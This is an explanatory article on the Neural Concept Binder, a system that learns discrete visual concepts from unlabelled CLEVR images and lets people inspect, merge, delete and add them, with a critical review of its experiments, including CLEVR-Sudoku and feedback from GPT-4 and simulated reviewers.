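# The Neural Concept Binder: learning visual concepts that people can inspect and revise

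## Why let people edit the concepts a network has learned

The Neural Concept Binder (NCB) is a computer vision system that learns visual concepts from unlabelled images. It separates the objects in a picture, splits each one into properties such as colour and shape, and replaces each property with a symbol from a stored table. People can open that table, look at example images for each symbol and change the entries that seem wrong. Wolfgang Stammer, Antonia Wüst, David Steinmann and Kristian Kersting, a team based at the Technical University of Darmstadt, presented the system at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. Their paper, *Neural Concept Binder*, takes its definition of a concept from psychology: "the label of a set of things that have something in common". In NCB a concept is one value of one object property, such as "purple".

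The system serves an older aim of Stammer's. On a personal web page, Stammer asks how to create capable AI models that "allow users to understand and interact with their internal representations", meaning the numbers or symbols a model uses to encode an input. Stammer believes that AI systems should explain their decisions in "verifiable, concept-level statements", and that people should be able to reply, as they would in a conversation. People should therefore be able to read what a model has learned and change it.

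### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The case for the second demand starts with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to answer arithmetic questions in the early 1900s until careful observers found that he was reacting to cues from the people around him. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) retell the story in *CLEVR* as a warning about statistical learning, since a model can also rely on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. Researchers call such a cue a confounder if it predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Ordinary accuracy scores will not reveal that a model relies on a confounder if the test images contain it too.

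Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, found that a classifier had learned to rely on a source tag in the bottom left corner of many horse pictures in a standard photo collection. Earlier researchers had exposed similar behaviour but mostly hadn't tried to correct it. To correct it, Schramowski and colleagues proposed explanatory interactive learning (XIL), which puts a person in the training loop.

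In each round of XIL, the model picks an image, predicts its label and produces an explanation, typically a heat map of the regions that contributed to the prediction. An expert checks both and does nothing if they are right. If the prediction is wrong, the expert supplies the correct label. XIL is designed mainly for cases where the prediction is correct but the explanation is bad. In these cases, the expert marks the parts of the image that should not have mattered. One way to train the network on these marks is to add copies of the image with the same label but with the marked part randomised, so that this part no longer predicts the label. Another is to add a penalty to the training objective based on the squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its features in the marked region. This penalty is large when small changes in the region would change the prediction. After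 the model is retrained, the process repeats until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

Schramowski and colleagues first tried this on small pictures of clothing, each with a patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the class during training but was random in the test. Without correction, the network's accuracy on the test images was 48%. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised accuracy to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%.

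Their main case was Cercospora leaf spot, a disease of sugar beet. The team photographed discs of healthy and infected leaf on agar, a nutrient jelly, using ordinary colour cameras and hyperspectral ones, which record many more wavelengths. A network trained on the hyperspectral images told the two groups apart with 99% accuracy. That seemed suspiciously high for a hard task, and the heat maps showed why. For infected samples, the network was relying on the agar, even where the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, but that difference is useless for diagnosing plants in a field.

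A plant physiologist judged that the background was always a wrong reason, and the team retrained the network with a penalty on everything outside the leaf. Accuracy on the ordinary test images fell from 99% to 95%, but this is weak evidence about which network is better because those images also contained the confounder. For a more useful comparison, the team overwrote the background of the test images with average values. With one choice of average, the uncorrected network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. With another, the uncorrected network scored 50%, which is chance level for two classes, and the corrected one scored 82%.

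One reason for caution is that the interaction was simulated, with a single ruling by an expert turned into a mask for every image. Another is that the correction never fully removed the network's reliance on the background in the ordinary colour photographs. XIL also assumes that the explanation faithfully describes what the network does and that the expert is right.

### Correcting a concept instead of a region

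In the leaf study, the agar and the leaf occupied different pixels, so an expert could outline the region the network should use. Often an outline can't isolate the right feature, because an object's colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) introduced the idea of correcting concepts instead of pixels to this line of work. It uses handwritten digits to illustrate the difficulty. Each digit has its own colour in the training images, but the pairing changes in the test images. A simple network learned the colours, so its accuracy was 100% on the training images and 23% on the test images. Suppose the network calls a zero a nine because the zero has the colour that nines had in training. The heat map highlights the pixels of the zero, which is the right object, but it doesn't show that colour decided the answer. The paper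 compares this kind of explanation to a child who points at something but cannot say why it is relevant.

They give a second example with a scene of solid objects. The rule for a class is "a large cube and a large cylinder", but all the large cubes in the training images are grey. The heat map again correctly highlights the cube. A person would like to tell the network "never focus on the color to make your decision", but cannot express that by marking an image.

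Adding cubes and digits in other colours to the data works only if someone already knows what the confounder is and can produce the images. Stammer and colleagues regard this as inconvenient even for coloured digits, and for infected leaves it would mean growing and photographing new plants. They also cite an earlier attempt by other researchers to penalise wrong explanations on the digit images directly, which brought accuracy only to 31%. A statement about colour, by contrast, can apply to one image, a whole class or the whole dataset. But it can only be used with a model that represents colour separately, which most networks do not.

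### What labels cost, and what happens without them

The obvious way to get such a model is to teach it concepts that people have chosen in advance. They label the relevant properties in thousands of images and train the network to predict them. This requires a lot of prior knowledge, which is a problem in the scientific settings where XIL began, because the relevant properties may be what researchers hope to discover. The right concepts also depend on the task, since one user may need only "blue" while another needs three shades of it.

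*Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer, Memmel and colleagues, 2021; CVPR 2022) trained a network with less supervision, using pairs of images. Each pair was labelled with a kind of property that its two objects shared, such as colour, but not with the specific value, such as blue. For each kind of property, the network kept a short list of learned reference vectors and described an object by the vector it most resembled. For a pair sharing a colour, it swapped the two colour descriptions during training and then redrew both images. It could redraw them well only if the swapped descriptions captured what the objects had in common, so different shades of blue tended to end up at the same reference vector.

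Each test image showed one flat object in the centre, with four possible shapes, four colours and two sizes. A small classifier reading the network's encodings identified the combination of properties correctly 99.9% of the time. In two training runs, pentagons and circles shared an entry, so the researchers, acting as the user, moved the pentagons to an empty one. They also discouraged the network from using entries that were rarely needed. After these corrections the classifier scored 100%. The gain in accuracy means almost nothing because there was so little room for improvement. The more interesting result is that a person could spot the confusion and say how to fix it. However, somebody had to supply the pairs and state what each pair shared, and the method handled only one object per image. Stammer and colleagues noted that more complex scenes might need a separate step to extract the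 objects first.

NCB also drops the pairs. Its network trains by compressing and reconstructing images, which makes inspection necessary because the training objective rewards good reconstructions without reference to the categories people use. A network can reconstruct a purple sphere well while keeping two separate symbols for purple, or one symbol that mixes a colour with a size. *Neural Concept Binder* states explicitly that concepts learned this way are not guaranteed to match general knowledge of the domain, and that some alignment after training is inevitable before the concepts are used.

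So learning without labels still takes human work, but after training rather than before it. Instead of labeling thousands of images, a person looks through a table of concepts and checks whether each one makes sense. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many entries the table has and how easily a person can tell what each one stands for.

### Continuous and discrete encodings

How easily a person can tell depends a lot on the form of the encoding. A continuous encoding represents an object's colour as a row of numbers, any of which can shift slightly, while a discrete encoding represents it as a choice from a list, such as "symbol 3".

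Networks learn through many small adjustments. Continuous encodings suit this because a small adjustment produces a small change, which training can reinforce or discourage. These encodings can also hold fine distinctions, but people cannot read them directly, and they leak information. Numbers meant to encode colour can also contain faint traces of size or position, which a classifier can use. Someone who believes the classifier uses only colour would then be mistaken, and so would any correction based on that belief. *Neural Concept Binder* also lists poor generalisation to new cases among the problems of continuous encodings.

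A symbol leaves much less room for stray information, and people can name it, look up examples of it or use it in a logical rule. But discrete encodings are hard to learn. Most small adjustments don't change which symbol the network chooses, but at some point one switches it to another. In the experiments in *Interactive Disentanglement*, a rival network with discrete encodings averaged 75%, and its scores varied widely between runs that differed only in their seed, the random starting point of training. A continuous network given the same pairs and the same information about them reached 97%.

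NCB's neural encoder first learns continuous encodings, in which each object has a slot and each slot has a block for each property. NCB then looks up each block in a stored table, the retrieval corpus, and replaces it with a discrete symbol. The network therefore never has to learn, by small adjustments, which symbol to choose.

Stammer has since put the general point more strongly. Stammer defended a doctoral dissertation, *The Value of Symbolic Concepts for AI Explanations and Interactions*, in February 2025, according to a post on the Bluesky account wolfstammer.bsky.social (2025). Stammer now works at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, with an emphasis on compositionality, the building of complex descriptions out of reusable parts. On the institute's site, Stammer does not accept that interpretability requires giving up expressiveness, and calls compositionality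 "the mechanism that can bridge the two". It is an open question in this programme whether the parts should be concepts, objects, relations, logical propositions or small symbolic programs. The work has also moved towards larger models. RTG Neuroexplicit Models' *Welcome, Wolfgang Stammer!* (2025), a notice from the research training group that Stammer joined that November, mentions a particular emphasis on large vision-language models, which process images and text together.

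### The test images

NCB works at a much smaller scale. Most of its experiments use variants of CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes that Johnson and colleagues built to test visual reasoning. Each scene shows between three and ten solid objects. An object is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, in one of eight colours and one of two sizes, and is made of either shiny metal or matte rubber. These fifteen values combine to describe 96 kinds of object, which makes CLEVR a natural place to look for concepts that combine.

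CLEVR is also useful because the program that draws each scene records every property of every object. Researchers can therefore check the concepts a network has found without labels against these records, which they could not do with most photographs. But CLEVR's categories are unusually tidy. Johnson and colleagues themselves warned that high accuracy on CLEVR is not an end in itself, since a system designed by hand around its few shapes and colours might do well there and fail on real scenes.

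The NCB team also uses CLEVR-Easy, an easier version from *Neural Systematic Binder* (2022), the paper that NCB's neural encoder is based on. Every object in CLEVR-Easy is large and metallic, so only shape and colour vary, and there are 24 kinds of object instead of 96.

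## How an image becomes a list of discrete concepts

Given a CLEVR image of a purple sphere, a grey cube and a small green cylinder, NCB should return three short lists of symbols, one for each object. One symbol on the first list should stand for purple, another for sphere, and so on. The soft binder finds the objects and separates their properties, which it describes in continuous numbers. The hard binder then replaces those numbers with symbols.

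### Finding objects and separating their properties

NCB's soft binder is SysBinder, the encoder from *Neural Systematic Binder*. Its first layers turn the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing a small area of the image and its position. The encoder also fills a fixed number of slots with random numbers, so at the start no slot belongs to any object.

A procedure called slot attention ties slots to objects. The network scores how well each slot matches each area and converts the scores into weights. For slot $i$ and area $l$, the weight is

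$$A_{i,l}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{D})}{\sum_{n}\exp(q_n\cdot k_l/\sqrt{D})}$$

Here $q_i$ is a vector computed from the slot, $k_l$ is a vector computed from the area, $D$ is the number of entries in each vector, and the sum runs over all the slots. The slots' weights for any one area therefore add up to 1, so the slots compete for regions of the image. If one slot has a weight of 0.9 for a patch of the purple sphere, the others share the remaining 0.1. The network then updates each slot using a weighted average of the features, and repeats the process. After a few rounds, each object should have its own slot, and a spare slot may hold the background.

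In plain slot attention, a slot mixes everything about its object in a single vector. SysBinder divides each slot into blocks of equal length and updates every block through its own small network. NCB uses 8 blocks per slot for CLEVR-Easy and 16 for CLEVR. After each update, the encoder rebuilds the block from a list of learned vectors called a codebook:

$$s_i^j \leftarrow \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{s_i^j\,(M^j)^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_B}}\right)M^j$$

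In this formula, $s_i^j$ is block $j$ of slot $i$, $D_B$ is the number of values in a block, and the rows of $M^j$ are the codebook vectors for block $j$. The softmax turns the block's similarity to each codebook vector into positive weights that sum to 1. The new block is the weighted average of the codebook vectors. For example, the colour block of a purple object might be 70% of one codebook vector and 30% of another.

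No one specifies which block should encode colour. The codebook seems to help blocks specialise. When the SysBinder team removed it, the slots still separated the objects and held about as much information about them, but the blocks separated that information by property much less cleanly. The number of blocks also matters. Objects in CLEVR-Easy vary in colour, shape and position, yet four blocks separated these properties poorly and eight did better. With more blocks than properties, several blocks can encode the same property.

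### Looking up a symbol

The codebook does not yet supply symbols, because a block can be any mixture of its vectors. Two purple spheres in different light can have slightly different mixtures. To get symbols, NCB uses a second table, the retrieval corpus, which has a separate part for each block. Each entry $l$ for block $j$ pairs a stored encoding, $\mathrm{enc}_l^j$, with a concept number, $v_l$. Given a new block encoding $z_i^j$, the hard binder finds the nearest entry and copies its number:

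$$l^*=\arg\min_l\, d(\mathrm{enc}_l^j,\, z_i^j), \qquad c_i^j=v_{l^*}$$

The $\arg\min$ picks the entry with the smallest distance $d$, which in NCB is ordinary straight-line distance. Real blocks are long, but an invented block of two numbers is enough to show the rule at work. Suppose the corpus for this block has three entries and the new encoding is (0.82, 0.24):

| Stored encoding | Concept | Distance from (0.82, 0.24) |
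|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.16 |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 2 | 0.06 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 3 | 0.98 |

The block becomes concept 2, and whatever uses the output receives only that number. A slightly different input, (0.86, 0.18), would be closer to the first entry and become concept 1. If both concepts represent purple, two nearly identical purple objects get different symbols. An input of (0.5, 0.5) is not close to any entry but would still become concept 2, because the rule cannot return "none of these".

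In a real corpus, many entries can share one concept number. The NCB team also tried a majority vote among several nearest entries, but it brought no improvement.

### Building the corpus

NCB's training has two steps. In the first, the soft binder learns to produce blocks from which a decoder can recreate the image. *Neural Concept Binder* writes the objective as the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, but the SysBinder setup it reuses is less direct. A separate network compresses the image into a grid of discrete codes, and a transformer predicts these codes one at a time from the blocks and the preceding codes. When the SysBinder team substituted a simpler decoder that draws each object separately, the blocks became much worse at separating properties.

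The second step builds the corpus. NCB runs the trained encoder on images that each contain a single object and keeps the slot with the highest attention value, on the assumption that this slot holds the object. In a check on 2,000 such images, this method chose the same slot as a selection based on the true object outlines 99.45% of the time. NCB then sorts the encodings from each block position into their own set of clusters.

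The clustering method, HDBSCAN, finds densely packed regions of encodings separated by sparser ones. It builds a tree that records how small dense groups merge into larger ones as the density requirement loosens, and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of densities. The user sets the smallest group that counts as a cluster and the number of neighbours that a point in a dense region must have. The NCB team tried nine values for each setting and chose among the results using a density-based score, so this step needs no labels either. For each cluster, the corpus stores one prototype, which is the average of its members, and a set of exemplars.

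The method does not fix the number of clusters in advance, so one colour may get several concepts. CLEVR has only fifteen property values, but most blocks in the CLEVR models have up to 50 concepts each, and a few have many more. With 16 blocks, a person checking the whole table might have to review hundreds of concepts.

The team used single-object images to make inspection simpler, since each example image then shows only the object in question. They expect the slots' attention weights would also make it easy to build a corpus from images with several objects.

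### How much information the symbols keep

The hard binder discards much of SysBinder's description of an object, reducing 2,048 numbers to at most 16 symbols. To see what information remained, the team trained decision trees, simple classifiers that apply a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict an object's properties from its encoding. They trained a separate tree for each of CLEVR's labelled properties (shape, colour, size and material) and averaged the accuracies. They repeated the test with 2,000, 200, 50 and 20 training encodings.

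The comparison includes SysBinder's continuous encodings and four discrete alternatives, three of which are versions of SysBinder. The first trains normally, then replaces each mixture with the codebook vector that has the largest weight. The second gradually sharpens the softmax during training until a single vector dominates, and the third uses a very sharp softmax from the start. The fourth alternative is NLOTM, from *Neural Language of Thought Models* (Wu, Lee and Ahn, 2024). It also divides slots into blocks, but it replaces each block with the nearest codebook vector throughout training, so the network has to learn its encodings and symbols together.

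Average accuracy on CLEVR, in per cent, by number of training encodings:

| Encoding | 2,000 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SysBinder, continuous | 98.86 | 97.61 | 93.25 | 79.11 |
| NCB | 97.26 | 96.80 | 94.67 | 88.57 |
| SysBinder, gradually sharpened | 88.90 | 83.17 | 68.81 | 58.58 |
| SysBinder, discrete after training | 86.22 | 81.13 | 61.67 | 49.79 |
| NLOTM | 54.10 | 50.17 | 43.60 | 41.52 |
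| SysBinder, sharp from the start | 36.46 | 36.46 | 36.46 | 36.46 |

With 2,000 training encodings, the symbols were only 1.6 points less accurate than the continuous version. That is a strong result for such heavy compression, although CLEVR's few tidy categories are easy to express in symbols. The bottom row matches random guessing, which is right one time in three for shape, one in eight for colour and one in two for both size and material, an average of 36.46%. Training with a sharp softmax from the start therefore taught the network nothing useful. NLOTM did only a little better than guessing, and its results varied widely between seeds.

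A test by Wu and colleagues suggests one reason why bare symbols can be hard to use. Each image contained four flat shapes, and a classifier had to find the odd one out. It was trained on nine shapes and four colours, then tested on three other shapes and three other colours. Given only the symbol numbers from NLOTM, it was right 46.8% of the time. Given the codebook vectors behind those numbers, it was right 99.1% of the time, compared with 67.6% for SysBinder's continuous encodings. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier cannot infer from the numbers alone that two symbols both mean blue, whereas two vectors for blue will be similar. NCB's output has the same weakness whenever a colour has more than one concept, but NCB can attach one concept number to many stored encodings, while in NLOTM every codebook vector has its own number.

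When the training encodings are cut to 1% of the original number, from 2,000 to 20, accuracy with NCB's symbols falls by nearly nine points on CLEVR, and the error rate rises from under 3% to over 11%. On CLEVR-Easy, accuracy falls by about five points, from 99.02% to 94.22%. *Neural Concept Binder* says that accuracy "remains nearly constant" even at 1%, which is too generous. The phrase does fit the results down to 50 encodings, where NCB has lost less than three points on CLEVR.

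The comparison with the other encodings is more convincing. When the number of encodings is cut from 2,000 to 20, the continuous version's score falls by almost 20 points on CLEVR and 35 on CLEVR-Easy. With so few examples, a decision tree can easily pick one of 2,048 numbers that happens to match the labels, and it has far fewer chances to do so with 16 symbols. NCB's lead with 20 encodings is convincing on CLEVR-Easy, where the continuous version scores 64.88%. On CLEVR the lead is nine points, but its size is uncertain because there are only three seeds and the standard deviations are about five and nine points.

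Much of this advantage depends on good clustering. The team replaced HDBSCAN with k-means, a simpler method that assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. Accuracy on CLEVR stayed at 97.26% with 2,000 encodings but dropped to 73.52% with 20, below the accuracy of the continuous version. A tree apparently needs many examples to compensate for poor clusters.

The search over HDBSCAN's settings did not help. The default settings scored 90.51% with 20 encodings, two points more than the settings the search chose. The team suspects the density score was a poor guide for the search, but they still recommend searching when nothing is known about suitable settings. Storing exemplars as well as prototypes added about one point on CLEVR with 20 encodings and almost four on CLEVR-Easy.

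### Where this stage breaks

The hard binder depends on the soft binder's encodings, so if a block mixes colour with size, its clusters will too, and no choice of HDBSCAN settings can separate them. The NCB team name this dependence as a limitation, and they measured a mild form of it by stopping the soft binder's training early. After 50 epochs, or passes through the training images, accuracy with 20 encodings was 83.46% instead of 88.57%. The loss was modest, but these encoders were still fairly good. The SysBinder team describe their encoder's absolute performance as "still far from perfect", and they tested it only on computer-generated scenes.

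Position causes a different problem because an object can be anywhere in the scene, so encodings of position have no natural gaps for a density-based method to find. Some of the blocks with unusually many concepts encode position, while others contain nothing useful. The property-prediction test does not reveal this failure because it does not cover position. The continuous block still contains the object's position, and a person can edit the corpus so that NCB classifies it only as left or right.

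### Dividing the object differently

In *LINSLOT*, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing every slot into equal blocks may poorly match how properties are encoded. Their measurements on CLEVR-Hard, a CLEVR variant with 137 colours, give this objection some support. When they changed one property of an object, the resulting changes in its slot spread over about seven dimensions for colour and about three for material, by one measure of effective dimension.

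Their own system, LinSlot, first learns whole slots, then extracts the blocks in a separate stage. It assumes that a slot is approximately the sum of contributions from its object's properties. If so, changing red to blue should shift a slot in the same direction whatever the object's shape. Gandhi and colleagues tested this in existing slot models by comparing the shifts from separate pairs of images. In one model on CLEVR-Easy, the similarity between shifts was 0.75 when the property change was the same and 0.16 when it was different, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. In LinSlot's second stage, blocks compete for parts of the slot much as slots compete for parts of the image.

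On CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, LinSlot was better than SysBinder at giving each block a single property, keeping each property in a single block, and separating the objects. Its results also varied less between random seeds. But on CLEVR-Hard and a version of CLEVR with textured surfaces, its blocks held less information about the properties than the best method's blocks, until the researchers switched to a decoder that works directly from the blocks.

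Gandhi and colleagues cite NCB but do not test it, and LinSlot's blocks are continuous. Since NCB's hard binder can cluster any blocks, LinSlot could in principle replace SysBinder as the soft binder, but neither paper tries the combination. LinSlot also keeps some of the uniformity that Gandhi and colleagues criticise, because its blocks are all the same size and their number is fixed in advance. Gandhi and colleagues prove that their assumptions determine the blocks, apart from their order and a constant shift. But the proof takes the slots as given and requires the combined size of the blocks to be no larger than the slot. In the models they trained, each block is as large as the slot, so the guarantee does not cover those models.

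Others doubt that unlabelled images are enough. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, cite a theoretical result that a network cannot learn meaningful concepts without supervision unless it has built-in assumptions. A network can reconstruct images equally well from separate encodings of colour and size or from two blends of them, and the images alone give no reason to prefer either. NCB has built-in assumptions, such as slots, blocks and small codebooks, so the result does not rule it out, but its concepts may still not match people's.

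Tiwari and colleagues therefore supply labels for a small share of the images and reserve part of each slot for each named property. With labels for 1% of CLEVR's 70,000 training images, their system identified size with 88% accuracy and shape with 71%, but colour with only 22% (guessing would give 12.5%). Colour accuracy reached 79% with labels for 15% of the images.

In a follow-up to their earlier work, *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning*, Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026) also object to equal divisions, arguing that a fixed size for every property leaves too little space for the difficult ones and wastes space on the easy ones. During training, their system moves dimensions from properties it has learned well to those that lag behind. With 1% of labels, its average accuracy on CLEVR was 64%, or 77% when it used features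 from DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. With 15% of labels, the figures were 90% and 94%.

These percentages are not comparable with NCB's 88.57% because NCB's decision trees start from the encoding of an individual object, while the systems with partial labels also have to find the objects in crowded scenes. The labels give each part of the encoding a name, so nobody has to work out afterwards what it stands for, but someone must choose the properties before training.

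## How people inspect and revise the concepts, and what revision changed

After training, NCB has a table of numbered concepts whose meanings nobody has yet worked out. In one model trained on CLEVR-Easy, block 8 seems to encode colour. Most of its concepts match a single colour, but concepts 9 and 10 both look purple and concept 8 is ambiguous. Anyone who wants to rely on this block has to notice these problems and decide how to handle them.

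### Four kinds of inspection

The simplest way to inspect a concept is to look at its examples. NCB can show the exemplars stored in the corpus, or search other images for objects that get the same symbol. The team found the two purples and the ambiguous concept by looking at exemplars. In block 2, three concepts seemed to encode shape and a fourth was again unclear.

A user can also ask why an object has concept 10 and not concept 9, and compare examples of both. If the only visible difference is the lighting, most people will have no use for the distinction.

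If every example of a concept is a purple sphere, a person can't tell from the examples whether the block encodes colour or shape. A third kind of inspection tests this by showing what an object would look like with a different concept. NCB replaces one block of the object's encoding with a stored encoding of the other concept, and the decoder redraws the image. When the team did this with block 2, the object's shape changed. As a check, they also swapped in an exemplar of the concept the object already had, and the shape stayed the same.

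Finally, users can compare the distances between stored encodings to see which concepts the encoder represents as similar. If the two purple concepts are close together, that supports treating them as one. If neighbouring concepts look unrelated to a person, the soft binder has probably failed to separate the properties, which gives the user reason not to trust the block.

### Editing the corpus

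The three-entry corpus from the earlier example illustrates what each edit does. It stores (0.9, 0.1) as concept 1, (0.8, 0.3) as concept 2 and (0.1, 0.9) as concept 3. The table below gives the symbol for each of three new encodings, first with the original corpus and then after three edits, each made separately to the original.

| New encoding | Original | Merge 2 into 1 | Delete 2 | Add (0.5, 0.5) as 4 |
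|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.86, 0.18) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.82, 0.24) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0.45, 0.55) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Merging replaces one concept number with another throughout the block's part of the corpus and leaves the stored vectors unchanged. If concepts 1 and 2 both mean purple, merging them gives the first two encodings the same symbol.

Deleting a concept removes its entries, so each object that had it gets the concept of the nearest remaining entry. For (0.82, 0.24) the result is the same as merging, but (0.45, 0.55) is now closest to concept 3, which may be a different colour. Deleting the ambiguous concept in block 8 would likewise assign each of its objects to the nearest colour concept, whether or not that colour is correct. A user can also delete a single misplaced exemplar and keep the rest of the concept.

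To add a concept, the user runs example images through the encoder and stores the resulting encodings under a new number. Storing them under an existing number broadens that concept instead.

None of these edits changes the encoder's weights, so they are quick, and easy to undo if someone has kept a copy of the corpus. But they can't recover a distinction that the encoder doesn't make. That requires finetuning the encoder, which the NCB team suggest doing with partial labels or XIL. They did not test this because it would resemble existing methods.

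One experiment tested whether edits could make better use of position, which varies continuously and so clusters badly. It simulated a user who had found the position block and only needed to know whether an object was in the left or right half of the image. In one version, the user went through the block's concepts and merged them into two, left and right. In the other, the user discarded the block's entries and stored encodings of example images from each side. Both versions let a classifier predict left or right from the new symbols. The second probably takes less work, since the user doesn't have to interpret the old concepts first. The test used one seed and a very coarse question about position, but it shows that a user can get a new concept out of the encoder without retraining it.

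### Sudoku with objects for digits

The team built CLEVR-Sudoku, a task that depends on the concepts, to test whether revision makes them more useful. Pictures of single objects replace the digits of an ordinary Sudoku, so every 1 in a puzzle might be a yellow sphere. The CLEVR-Easy version distinguishes digits by shape and colour, and the CLEVR version also uses size and material. The objects that stand for each digit change from puzzle to puzzle, so each puzzle comes with one, three, five or ten labelled examples per digit. In the main test, 51 of the 81 cells contain pictures and 30 are empty.

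NCB only turns the pictures into symbols. A decision tree learns from the examples which symbols go with which digit, then assigns a digit to each of the 51 pictures. A standard Sudoku program fills in the empty cells. It eliminates digits that break the rules, tries one of those left, and backtracks if that digit leads to a contradiction.

A puzzle fails if the tree misclassifies even one picture, so an independent 1% chance of error on each picture would make about 40% of puzzles fail. Unlike in ordinary Sudoku, more empty cells make the task easier, because there are fewer pictures to classify. With five examples per digit, the success rate using NCB's symbols was 21% on CLEVR puzzles with 10 empty cells and 35% on those with 50.

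With ten examples and the usual 30 empty cells, NCB's symbols solved 63.21% of the CLEVR-Easy puzzles and 38.24% of the CLEVR ones. A slot attention network trained on labelled properties solved 44.36% and 77.71%, respectively. Oddly, this network did worse on CLEVR-Easy, which has fewer properties. The team attributes this to digits in CLEVR-Easy sharing colours and shapes more often, so that a mistake about one property has a larger effect. They think NCB's redundant concepts reduce this effect.

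NCB's scores varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of about 27 points on both versions, compared with less than 3 for the supervised network. With so much variation and only three seeds, NCB's lead on CLEVR-Easy is uncertain, but NCB is clearly behind on CLEVR.

The discretised version of SysBinder solved no puzzles. With its symbols, the tree misread 87% of the pictures on CLEVR-Easy even with ten examples per digit, about the error rate of guessing among nine digits. This is hard to reconcile with the property test, where the same kind of encoding gave 78% accuracy on CLEVR-Easy after training on 50 objects, fewer than the 90 the tree had here. *Neural Concept Binder* does not explain the difference, so the zero scores are weak evidence of how much the hard binder adds.

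### Revising the concepts and trying again

The team then revised the corpora using feedback from two sources. The first was GPT-4, which listed the visible properties in some sample images and used that list to describe the exemplars of each concept. Fixed rules converted the descriptions into edits. The rules deleted a concept if its exemplars had no property in common, so a single wrong description could delete a good concept. They merged two concepts if all the exemplars of both shared a property.

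The second source was "simulated human feedback" from a decision tree trained to predict the objects' true properties from NCB's symbols. The team deleted the concepts that contributed little to the tree's predictions. This process did not involve inspecting example images or merging concepts, and none of the experiments had human participants.

If every concept in a block was marked for deletion in the feedback, the team gave them all the same symbol instead of deleting them, which left the block with no information. If all but one were marked, the team likewise gave the marked concepts a shared symbol, so that NCB could still distinguish objects with the remaining concept from the others.

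Puzzles solved, in per cent, with standard deviations:

| Feedback | CLEVR-Easy, 1 example | CLEVR-Easy, 10 examples | CLEVR, 1 example | CLEVR, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.13 ± 4.42 | 63.21 ± 27.45 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 38.24 ± 26.97 |
| GPT-4 | 34.61 ± 43.46 | 61.83 ± 26.10 | 1.11 ± 1.19 | 27.75 ± 20.14 |
| Simulated human | 54.41 ± 37.40 | 70.10 ± 21.52 | 3.23 ± 4.55 | 48.97 ± 37.13 |
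| Simulated human, weak models left out | 50.81 ± 45.38 | 70.43 ± 26.35 | 4.84 ± 4.82 | 72.68 ± 19.53 |

Revision helped most on CLEVR-Easy with one example per digit, probably because it left fewer irrelevant symbols for the tree to use. But the effect was uneven across models. GPT-4's mean of 34.61% and its standard deviation imply that one model reached about 96% while the other two stayed below 8%.

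On CLEVR with ten examples, GPT-4's feedback lowered the score from 38.24% to 27.75%. The team attributes the drop to inconsistent descriptions, which led to the loss of useful concepts. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence of how a current model would do. The test would be easy to repeat because the puzzles are public. The AIML-TUDA account on the data-sharing site Hugging Face offers six sets of 1,000.

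Simulated human feedback raised the same score to 48.97%. The 72.68% in the last row is higher partly because the team also left out models whose blocks looked badly separated under similarity inspection. The reported figures imply that they dropped one of the three CLEVR models, and that it solved under 2% of the puzzles even after revision. The other two cannot have averaged more than 57% before revision, so revision raised their average by at least 15 points. Spotting a bad model is a legitimate use of inspection, but it only helps someone who has another model to use instead.

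These gains show what well-informed deletion can achieve, but they are weaker evidence of what people would achieve, because the simulated reviewer had labels for exactly the properties that define the digits. A person looking at exemplars would have to work out what each concept meant before judging whether the puzzles needed it. The experiment also doesn't show how well a person would merge the two purples, the team's own example of a useful revision. The team tried merging only with GPT-4's feedback and in the left-right test.

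GPT-4's mistakes were accidental, but the team warn that a malicious user could also corrupt the concepts on purpose. They say others can detect and limit the damage by inspecting the corpus. That is plausible for a crude merge, since red and blue objects would appear among the examples of one concept. A deletion is harder to spot because it leaves no examples to inspect. Comparing the corpus with a saved copy would reveal either change, but the team did not test how well any of this works.

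### Studies with real people

Research on concept bottleneck models gives some idea of how people might use NCB. These models first predict named concepts, then use them to predict the answer. A user who sees a wrong concept can correct it and get a new answer. This correction, called an intervention, applies to one image, whereas an edit to NCB's corpus applies to every later image.

The closest parallel to NCB's deletions is a user study in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022). Thirty people chose concepts to remove from classifiers that had learned misleading associations, and each removal changed the whole model. Their choices improved the classifiers about half as much as finetuning did, and over 80% as much as an automatic search for the best deletions. This is encouraging for NCB, but the concepts in the study already had names, unlike NCB's.

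Evidence on interventions is more mixed. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise to diagnose ten skin images each, helped by a model that got about 70% of them right. Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model suggesting moves. Many of the participants who could adjust the model's concepts with sliders never did so. Seven of the 12 experts used the sliders, as did 23 of the 52 Blackjack players who had them.

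Experts who intervened were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. The Blackjack players showed no significant gain in accuracy either, although those who intervened agreed with the model more often. Participants chose whether to intervene, so these comparisons could also reflect differences between the people who did and those who did not.

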